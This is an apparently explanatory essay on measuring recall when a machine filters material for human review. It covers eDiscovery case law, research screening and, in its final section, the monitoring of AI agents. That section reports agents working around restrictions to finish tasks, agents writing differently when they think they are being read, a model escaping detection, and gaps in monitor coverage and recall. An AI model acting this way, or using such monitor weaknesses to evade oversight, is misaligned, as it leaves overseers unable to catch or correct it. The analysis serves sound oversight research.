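Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, address this problem by comparing a review's recall with what a full manual review would have achieved. They argue that recall estimates are valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process under test, and useful only for comparing methods. They present two strategies for making this comparison, both of which build blind judgements into the review itself, and illustrate them with the Irish insurer's case. The paper also cites Horvitz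 and Thompson (1952), who set out the general method of weighting each sampled item by the number of items it represents.

The weak reviewers' 57% recall is mostly due to their own errors, not the two-pass design. If they had read all 100,000 emails, they would have kept 60% of the responsive ones, only three percentage points more. If they still accepted 2% of the irrelevant emails, they would also have let through 1,980 of them instead of 76, and precision would have been 23% instead of 88%.

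## What courts and agreements require

In US federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the standard of reasonable and proportionate effort. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer signs each response to certify that it follows a reasonable inquiry, which does not require reading the whole collection. A party may therefore leave most of its documents unread, but the two sides often disagree about how many relevant documents it can reasonably miss.

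### From test case to settled practice

The first published US opinion to approve TAR came in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit against an advertising group. According to Burns and Morton's *Technology-Assisted Review* (2014), the defence had about three million documents and proposed to review only the 40,000 that its software ranked highest, at $5 each. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck rejected this proposal because proportionality depends on results as well as cost, and a fixed cutoff might leave out many highly responsive documents.

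A fixed budget can rule out high recall from the start. If 2% of three million documents are responsive, there are 60,000 of them, and reviewers who read only 40,000 documents can find at most two-thirds, even with a perfect ranking. Reading more can raise recall, but once only one in twenty of the next documents is responsive, each additional one costs $100 to find. Under the proportionality rule, a judge has to decide whether the case justifies that cost.

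Peck approved a process instead of a numerical standard. The defence would train the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, with more rounds if the results had not settled. It would then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to look for highly relevant ones. It also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it read in these steps, except privileged ones. The final sample was an elusion test, which covered only documents the software had discarded, so it could not reveal relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. Even if the sample contained no highly relevant documents, the discarded set could still have contained a few thousand.

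The plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify such a production as "complete and correct". Peck answered that this wording covers only initial disclosures at the start of a case, and that the certificate for later responses allows for proportionality. He told the parties that the process was "not going to be perfect" and only had to be significantly better than the alternatives at a much lower cost.

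In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it "black letter law" that courts will let a producing party use TAR (Berman, Ghavi et al., *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). He also noted that courts were split on how much a party must reveal about its process.

These opinions show what judges accept but are not independent evidence that TAR is accurate. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck relied on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study, which did not test the software or the lawyers in the case before him.

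### Recall as a negotiated number

The rules don't specify a recall figure, so the parties negotiate one, often near 80%. Many lawyers also treat 70% as a pass mark. Grossman and Cormack trace this to a misunderstanding of research that found a good review typically has about 70% recall when measured against an independent reviewer's judgments. That finding does not mean a party may leave out three in ten of the documents it considers responsive.

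Recall depends on whose labels it is measured against. In one absurd example, a party could take a finished set of labels, change 30% of the responsive ones to non-responsive, and truthfully report 70% recall against the original set. Its recall against an independent reviewer's labels would be at most 49%.

An agreement also has to specify which steps the target covers. An 80% target could mean either of two things in a two-pass review:

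| Reviewer recall | End-to-end recall if the first pass reaches 80% | First-pass recall needed for 80% end to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 76% | 84% |
| 85% | 68% | 94% |
| 70% | 56% | Impossible |

The court in *In re Biomet* (2013) overlooked this distinction. Before TAR, the company had run a keyword search with an estimated recall of about 60%. According to Grossman and Cormack, the court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". But the whole process could have found at most about 60% of the relevant documents. If the classifier and the reviewers had each had 85% recall, it would have found only about 43%.

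### What the Broiler Chicken order samples

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), adopted a much better check. Maura Grossman was the special master, an expert whom the court appointed to help manage the case. After a party believes it has found substantially all its responsive documents, it draws a random sample from each group:

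| Group | Sample if the party used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents the review found responsive | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a human reviewer rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents TAR excluded from human review | 2,000 | None |
| Documents removed earlier by keywords or other filters | None | None |

The check includes documents that reviewers rejected. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 sampled documents in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or its earlier label. The party then scales each group's results up to the group's full size to estimate recall for the whole review.

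This check would probably have revealed the mistaken rejections in Redgrave's active-learning review. About 3.7% of the documents the reviewers rejected were responsive by the expert's standard, so a sample of 500 rejections would have contained about 19 responsive documents.

Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is "consistent with" an adequate review but is not proof of one. The other side receives the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the party had not already identified for production. The two sides then discuss how many documents the review missed and whether they add anything new. If a substantial number of the missed documents are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues. A party with 72% recall might therefore pass if its misses were copies of routine notices, while one with 82% might fail if it had missed a whole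 category of important emails.

The protocol has two weaknesses. It assumes that the collection was still adequate after keywords and other filters had reduced it, so a poor keyword search could lose many responsive documents without lowering the recall estimate. Grossman and Cormack's later model protocol adds a sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords excluded. The order also lets someone from the original review serve as the expert, and that person may misunderstand the same documents again.

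### The Antitrust Division's model agreement

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice offers a model agreement to companies that use predictive coding to answer its merger inquiries. Under the agreement, a company may not use human review or search terms to remove documents that the software identified as responsive, unless the Division agrees in writing. The only other exception is review to identify privileged documents.

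The company also may not use keywords or other filters to shrink the collection before the classifier runs, except to remove duplicates. So for documents that the software can classify, the process has the same recall as the classifier. People review paper documents and files with too little text to classify, and the Division warns that spreadsheets and presentations may also need human review.

The agreement leaves blanks for the recall target, its margin of error and the confidence level, which the two sides negotiate. To check for missed documents, the company draws five random samples from the non-responsive documents. The Division chooses one or two, and its staff usually read them in less than a day. Unlike a company's own reviewers, the staff have little reason to apply a strict standard of relevance. The agreement provides for a meeting to discuss any disagreements.

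The model agreement doesn't explain why it bars human review, but the Division has good reasons to want the ban. Without human review, reviewers can't reject responsive documents, whether by mistake or to protect the company, and the Division doesn't have to audit their decisions. The company also saves the cost of the second pass. An article on JD Supra quotes Tracy Greer, the Division's senior lawyer for electronic discovery, as saying that TAR promises to reduce costs for merging companies.

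The main drawback is that the company hands over the classifier's false positives. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce their number, but the recall target limits how far the company can raise it. Too many irrelevant documents can burden the recipient. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2018 antitrust case against several airlines in which one defendant's production had 97% recall but only 17% precision. It contained 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive.

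Some of the irrelevant documents may be private. Bauer, writing for the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, gives examples ranging from grocery lists to medical information and "romantic indiscretions". The exception for privilege doesn't protect an employee's email about an illness. Checking for misses exposes more of this material, because the documents in the Division's samples are almost all irrelevant if the classifier has worked well. Katten's *TAR Transparency Required in New DOJ Model Second Request* reports that the Division's standard demand has required access to such documents since December 2016.

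The model agreement is therefore a poor default for ordinary lawsuits, where the recipient may be a competitor or a former employee. Keeling and colleagues raised the same concern when they defended human review. A company can reduce the risk without having people review every flagged document by searching those documents for health information, trade secrets and similar material. Under the model agreement, however, it would need the Division's consent to remove documents because they contain such material.

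### Generative AI in 2026

By the start of 2026, courts had said little about language models that make the final decision on responsiveness. In December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It considered the technology acceptable as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

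In January, two lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI for responsiveness decisions. They predicted that courts would start setting rules during the year, but that people would keep making those decisions for outgoing productions. In April, the Sedona Conference, an influential US legal research group, was still looking for gaps in existing guidance, according to the programme in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026).

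The first detailed ruling came on June 30 in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in the Northern District of California. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select documents, then had Relativity's aiR for Review make the final responsiveness decisions on 204,444 of them. People checked samples from each category of the tool's decisions. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. Peck, a retired judge now at the law firm DLA Piper, regards it as an extension of his opinion in *Da Silva Moore*. A webinar notice in Above the Law's *AI & GenAI In The Courts* also lists *EEOC v. Tesla* among the first orders to allow generative AI for responsiveness review, but such a notice is weak evidence of what the court decided.

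"Accept" is also a generous word for what happened in *Schulte*, because the plaintiffs never challenged LinkedIn's decision to let the tool have the final say. They made three other requests, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied them all:

- They wanted LinkedIn to stop filtering with search strings. Beeler held that filtering before machine review can be reasonable and proportionate, citing *Biomet* among other cases, and that the plaintiffs had not shown these strings to be deficient.
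- They wanted the tool to process the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents were at issue. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and Beeler found the cost disproportionate.
- They wanted validation figures, including estimates of elusion. Beeler found that LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the parties' agreed rules required, and that the plaintiffs needed to identify a specific deficiency before they could investigate the review itself.

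ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only LinkedIn has the documents needed to measure what the tool missed. Yet the plaintiffs must find a gap in the production before they can see the measurements. ComplexDiscovery suggests that requesting parties compare productions with other sources and look for missing people or email threads. That could reveal a large gap, but it is unlikely to reveal misses scattered across many conversations. But a right to audit every review on suspicion alone would make discovery slower and more expensive, even where the review was good.

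LinkedIn's own samples cannot measure everything either, because they leave out whatever the search strings removed.

*Schulte* is therefore evidence that a judge will treat this kind of review as ordinary TAR when nobody objects. It does not show how accurate the tool was, and it does not bind other courts. Two days later, another judge in the same district took a different approach to disclosure. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, a case about conventional TAR, the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Berman and colleagues explain that the sample would show how Uber had trained its software. It could also reveal documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

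Parties can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the terms of disclosure in advance. On July 7, a third judge in the district approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the agreement requires logs of changes to prompts, a sample of the discarded set at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. It also preserves privilege over documents that a party discloses by accident. Twigger adds in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that people must confirm the software's decisions on privilege. Berman and colleagues consider it an open question whether, without such an agreement, a court would order a party to disclose its prompts or the model's explanations for its decisions.

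The 3% limit is easy to meet when prevalence is low. In the example of 100,000 emails with 1,000 responsive ones, software that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 1%.

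## Uses outside litigation: research screening and the monitoring of AI agents

Parties to a lawsuit often accept about 80% recall, but researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to gather and weigh every study on a question, usually want 95% or more. A lawyer can often make a point with one of several emails, whereas a review bases its conclusion on all the studies together, and missing a few can change it. At 80% recall, a review that should include 20 trials would miss four. The missing trials may also differ from the rest, since studies with unusual wording are the easiest to overlook.

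Systematic reviewers already work in two passes. They first screen titles and abstracts. Abstracts often leave out details needed to decide whether a paper qualifies, so reviewers keep any paper that might. They then read the full text of the papers they kept and reject those that don't meet the criteria.

### Cochrane's trial classifier

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, relies heavily on randomised trials and has to pick them out of a constant stream of new publications. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, describe how they built a classifier for this in three steps:

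1. They trained it on 280,620 records from the medical database Embase, which volunteers had labelled. Of these, 20,454 reported randomised trials.
2. They set the threshold on another 49,025 records, aiming for 99% recall. Only 1,587 of these reported trials. At the chosen threshold, precision was 8%.
3. They tested the result on 44,007 trial records that Cochrane reviews had already included. The classifier found 43,783 of them, or 99.5%, and missed 224.

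At 8% precision, people check about 12 records for each trial they find. The classifier would have flagged roughly 20,000 of the 49,025 records in the second step, which would have cut the reading by about 60%. Cochrane's volunteers then check the flagged records.

This is probably the design's clearest success outside law, but the task suits it. Whether a paper reports a randomised trial is a narrow question that can be answered from most abstracts. The answer is also the same for every review, which is why so many labels were available. Someone still has to decide whether each trial is relevant to a particular review. The final test included only trials that reviewers had already found, so it can't measure how many trials both the reviewers and the classifier would miss. It also excluded trials whose abstracts were too short for the software to classify. Older records were more likely to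 be among the 224 trials the classifier missed.

### Language models and the 95% target

A language model needs no labelled examples, so a team can write down the criteria for a new review and start screening at once. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), in *SESR-Eval*, tested nine models on 24 published reviews in software engineering. The reviews had screened 34,528 papers between them and kept 12%. Huotala and colleagues would have considered a model useful as a first pass if it had at least 95% recall with about 50% precision. No model managed it. These are some of the results, averaged over the 24 reviews:

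| Model | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 39% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 34% |

Ministral 8B reached 100% recall by keeping practically everything.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the failure. The models also rated each paper's relevance from 1 to 7, so the researchers could test every cutoff. From the loosest cutoff to the strictest, average recall fell from 100% to 23%, while precision rose only from 12% to 50%. Results varied more between reviews than among the better models. Averaged over all nine models, recall was 86% on one review and 28% on another, so a good result on one topic is a poor predictor of the result on another.

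The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. The answer key also makes the tested models look somewhat worse than they were, because it consists of the original reviewers' decisions on titles and abstracts. If a cautious reviewer kept a paper at that stage and rejected it after reading it in full, a model that rejected it straight away is still marked as having missed it.

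The precision target is stricter than a two-pass design needs. If 120 of 1,000 papers are relevant, a model with 95% recall finds 114 of them. People then check 228 papers at 50% precision, or 570 at 20%. Checking 570 still saves 43% of the reading, and Cochrane uses its classifier at 8% precision. The most expensive model cost less than $40 per review, so money was not an obstacle either.

Anyone choosing a model for this job also has to choose a way of scoring it. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, argue that the usual scores pick the wrong models because they ignore how much worse it is to lose evidence than to waste effort. They illustrate this with a medical review of about 4,500 papers, 172 of them relevant. The cost column counts each miss as ten units and each false positive as one:

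| Model | Relevant papers found | False positives | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma:7b | 0 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| llama3-Athene:70b | 47 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| llama3.1:8b | 82 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

The most accurate model found none of the relevant papers. The other two do equally well if a miss counts as much as about 5.7 false positives, and the stricter one does better if a miss counts for less. Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that counting a miss as ten false positives is a judgement, and they expect the ratio to vary with the field and the kind of review. Even the best of the three models missed more than half of the relevant papers.

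They also rescored the software engineering benchmark with a cost-weighted measure. In one review of 9,695 papers, the model with the highest accuracy lost 63.3% of the relevant papers, while the model that scored highest on the weighted measure lost 5.8%. The second model's recall of 94.2% is close to the 95% target, but it doesn't show how many irrelevant papers people would have had to read. Of the 29 evaluations of language models that Madeyski and colleagues examined, five claimed to save work, and none of those five quantified the harm of losing relevant papers.

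They also recommend sending a paper to a person when the model fails to return a usable answer, which is easy to do. Some evaluations drop such papers, which hides a kind of miss that would matter in a real review.

### The same model, run twice

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared newer models with people on a harder question. Their review was about how people interpret one another's gaze, so a paper could contain plenty of eye-tracking data and still be irrelevant, or be relevant without using the expected terms. They preregistered the comparison, filing their plan before any of the screening they compared.

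A first look at titles left 1,131 records. Figalová screened all of them, and four trained students divided the same records among themselves. Three models then screened them in seven runs through ordinary chat interfaces. Recall here is measured against the 316 papers that turned out to be eligible on a full reading.

| Screened by | Records kept | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
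| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, files of about 100 records, first run | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, files of about 100 records, second run | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, ten records at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 records | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking, files of about 100 records | 63.1% | 77.2% |
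| Gemini 3 Thinking, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

Neither the models nor the human reviewers came near 95% recall. The best model runs matched human recall with far less human work. The lead reviewer spent almost 20 hours and the students 27, while each GPT-5.4 run on files of 100 records took perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of a person's time. But the same model's recall was 16 points lower when it received all the records in one file. The experiment changed more than one thing at a time, so it can't establish why. Even so, a recall figure for GPT-5.4 is incomplete without a description of how it received the records.

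The two GPT-5.4 runs on files of 100 used the same instructions and the same records. Their totals were almost identical, but they disagreed on 94 records, and 29 eligible papers passed only one of the two runs. A team that ran the model once would have lost 14 or 15 papers that the other run kept, and could not have detected this from the recall or the workload.

Running the model again is the obvious remedy, but it turns out to be a weak one. The first run missed 55 eligible papers, and these are the results of adding a second opinion and keeping whatever either of the two kept:

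| Second opinion | Missed papers recovered | Extra records to read in full | Combined recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model again | 15 of 55 | 55 | 87.3% |
| The lead reviewer | 46 of 55 | 155 | 97.2% |

The second run missed most of the same papers as the first. If the two runs had missed papers independently, only about nine of the 316 would have escaped both, but 40 did. Li and colleagues also used a repeat run when they audited rejected papers on urban heat, and this result supports their decision not to rely on it alone. The lead reviewer and the students together found 98.1%, the best result, and this pairing gave people no more to read than pairing the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4.

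However, the comparison favours the lead reviewer, Figalová, because she also decided alone which papers were eligible. A paper that she kept at the first stage and accepted at the second counts as a success for her, even if a colleague would have rejected it at both stages.

All these recall figures are probably too high. A record went on to full-text review only if at least one of four workflows had kept it: the lead reviewer, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run on files of 100 or the matching Gemini 3 run. Together they kept 922 records, and the team obtained the full text of 859. Any eligible paper among the 209 records that all four rejected is not among the 316 counted as eligible, so it can't count as a miss, which is partial verification bias again. If there were 20 such papers, the lead reviewer's recall would fall from 82.9% to 78%. There may well be a few, since a later run kept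 13 of the 209, and Figalová could not rule out two of those from their abstracts.

Any eligible paper among the 209 can only lower recall for the four workflows that chose what people would read in full. The other five could have caught some of those papers, so in principle their true recall could be slightly higher. The 63 papers that the team couldn't obtain might raise or lower the figures.

The initial title screening could matter more. Figalová rejected 4,160 records at that stage, and nobody checked them. She kept any title that left room for doubt, but if 1% of the rejected records were eligible, her recall over the whole search would be about 73%.

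### Monitoring AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and changing files. Each task leaves a transcript of what the agent saw and did, usually including its written reasoning. AI companies want to find the rare transcripts in which an agent did something unauthorised, but they produce far more transcripts than their staff can read. So a second model, called a monitor, reads them, and people review the ones it flags.

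OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, including their reasoning. Of the tens of millions of transcripts covered, about 1,000 had led to alerts of moderate severity and none to an alert at the highest level. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The most common problem was that agents too readily worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. OpenAI had seen no deliberate sabotage.

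If the total was 30 million transcripts, one in 30,000 raised a moderate alert, a far smaller share than that of responsive emails in any lawsuit described so far. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless transcripts would send people 30,000 false alarms. A strict threshold would produce an alert rate as low as OpenAI's, but the rate doesn't show how many problematic transcripts scored below it. The absence of top-level alerts could likewise mean that nothing serious happened or that the monitor missed it.

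OpenAI's one piece of evidence about recall was that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, along with other cases. The reports were independent of the monitor, so this does test recall, but only for misbehaviour that people noticed. In a hypothetical case, agents misbehave 1,000 times, conspicuously in 200 cases and quietly in 800. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases and none of the quiet ones. The monitor flags all the conspicuous cases and half of the quiet ones. It has caught everything employees reported, but its recall is 60%.

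Even a long list of employees' reports would not establish the classifier's recall. The 14-out-of-14 rule from Lewis and colleagues works only with a random sample of all the positives, and these reports are not a random sample.

A random sample of unflagged transcripts would be a better test in principle, but misbehaviour is so rare that the sample would be nearly useless for estimating recall. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour, the true rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be 0.1%, or 30,000 missed cases in 30 million transcripts. If one transcript in 30,000 is positive, people would have to read more than seven million to find the 246 positives needed to estimate recall to within five percentage points.

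The alternative is to plant known positives, as a review manager might do with lawyers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic and deliberate attempts to defeat the system. These tests can supply as many positives as testers choose to create, but they cover only incidents somebody has already caught and attacks the testers thought of.

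By October the system had also grown from one monitor into four automated layers followed by human review. The first layer is a set of probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. The next three are a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

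A sequence like this keeps the human workload small, but the product rule applies. If each of the four layers has 95% recall and passes on only what it flags, 81% of the misbehaviour reaches a person. If the reviewers also recognise 95% of the misbehaviour they see, end-to-end recall is 77%. Layers that each checked everything independently would avoid this problem but cost more to run.

OpenAI also has several models, some of them older, read the same transcripts. The gaze study suggests that this is a better use of money than having one model read everything twice. However, the models all come from one company and may miss more of the same things than a person and a model would.

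A monitor's coverage is separate from its recall on the transcripts it reads. Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage as of July in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a three-week outside review for the evaluation group METR.

OpenAI also sells monitoring to outside developers, who review the flags themselves. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, says a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed or the user broke a rule. The customer compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The guide also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Because the monitor runs after the fact, an agent may already have finished a harmful action when the alert arrives, so customers still need a person to approve consequential actions beforehand.

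### Paying people to read transcripts

A strict monitor spares its human reviewers, and a loose one needs a great many of them. Under a proposal from September 2026, an outside organisation would hire people to read transcripts that a monitor with very high recall and low precision had flagged. The estimate behind it is admittedly rough:

- A large training run produces about 10 trillion tokens of transcripts a month.
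- The monitor flags one part in a thousand, which leaves 10 billion tokens.
- About 1,000 people read all of it, at a total cost of $5 million a month.
- On a pessimistic view, they catch about 15 serious incidents a month.

That comes to about $330,000 per incident, which might be worth paying if the incidents are serious enough. But the headcount assumes an optimistic reading speed. The proposal allows one million tokens per person per month for attentive reading, so 1,000 people could cover the flagged material only if software made them ten times as fast. Each would then get through about 47,000 words an hour, roughly three times ordinary reading speed. In practice they would read summaries and excerpts, and would miss whatever the summaries left out. Without the tenfold gain, the job takes 10,000 people and $50 million a month. One critic relayed an AI model's estimate that the true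 cost was at least six times the stated one, which is roughly in line with that increase.

The readers would also rarely see a serious incident. With 15 a month spread across 1,000 readers, each would see one about every five and a half years. The evidence on whether document reviewers overlook rare items is mixed, but it would be rash to assume that these readers would recognise one when it appeared. The organisation would have to plant known cases in the queue to keep readers alert and to measure what share they caught.

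The plan also has practical difficulties. Transcripts contain company secrets and private data, so somebody would have to redact them, and redaction can remove the context that makes an action look wrong. The volume of transcripts is also likely to grow faster than any workforce. Even so, the proposal that readers begin with transcripts drawn at random, before a monitor has selected any, is worth keeping. Random reading is a poor way to catch rare incidents, but it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor was not set up to detect.

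### How far the legal evidence carries over

The three uses share the arithmetic but differ in ways that affect both the threshold and the audit:

| | Legal review | Research screening | Monitoring of AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of positives | Around 1% in many tests, 7% in Redgrave's | 3% in Cochrane's calibration set, 12% in the software benchmark | Unknown; perhaps one in tens of thousands |
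| Result of a miss | An incomplete production, possibly a penalty | A review with missing evidence | Anything from a trivial breach to serious harm |
| Who settles what counts | A senior lawyer on the case | Reviewers, after reading the full text | Often the person who set the task, if anyone asks |
| Can the items respond to the review? | No | No | Yes |

Research screening is similar enough to legal review that most of the lessons transfer. The main difference is that the second reading uses more information than the first. A lawyer checks the same email that the classifier scored, whereas a researcher moves from an abstract to the full paper. The extra information should raise reviewer recall, and it makes the answer key more reliable. But auditors have to fetch the paper to find out whether an abstract was wrongly rejected, so auditing rejections takes more work per item than it does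 in law.

The cost of missing an AI agent's misbehaviour varies so much that a single review threshold makes little sense. If a review costs $10, reviewers catch 95% of the misbehaviour they see and a miss costs $1,000, then under the earlier rule for a single item, people should read every transcript with more than about a 1% chance of misbehaviour. If a miss costs $1 million, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. No one can check whether a monitor's scores are accurate at that level without reading hundreds of thousands of transcripts. It is more workable to sort transcripts by what the agent was able to do, and have people read much more of the work in which it could delete data or change security settings.

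The gold standard is also less reliable for monitoring agents. Lawyers can consult the wording of the request, and researchers the eligibility criteria. But whether an agent overstepped may depend on what its user meant by a vague instruction, and two careful reviewers could disagree about that even after reading the whole transcript. Measuring the error rate of the human review would help, and it would take little work because the flagged transcripts are few enough for a second person to read blind.

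The difference in the last row of the table is the most serious obstacle to applying recall figures from litigation to AI agents. The engineers who wrote about the "air truck" were not trying to hide anything from a search engine, and their emails stayed the same however many times the lawyers searched. A company can therefore measure recall on a sample and apply the result to the rest of the collection. But an agent can write different text when it has reason to think it is being read. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that its newer model can sometimes escape detection under adversarial conditions.

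Even an agent with no such tendency poses a milder version of the problem. Developers correct the kinds of misbehaviour that a monitor catches but not those it misses, so the next model does less of what the monitor can detect. Over successive models, the remaining misbehaviour consists increasingly of kinds the monitor is bad at finding, and its recall can fall even though nobody has changed it. A recall figure based on last year's incidents would then be too high for this year's model, while the falling number of alerts would look reassuring.
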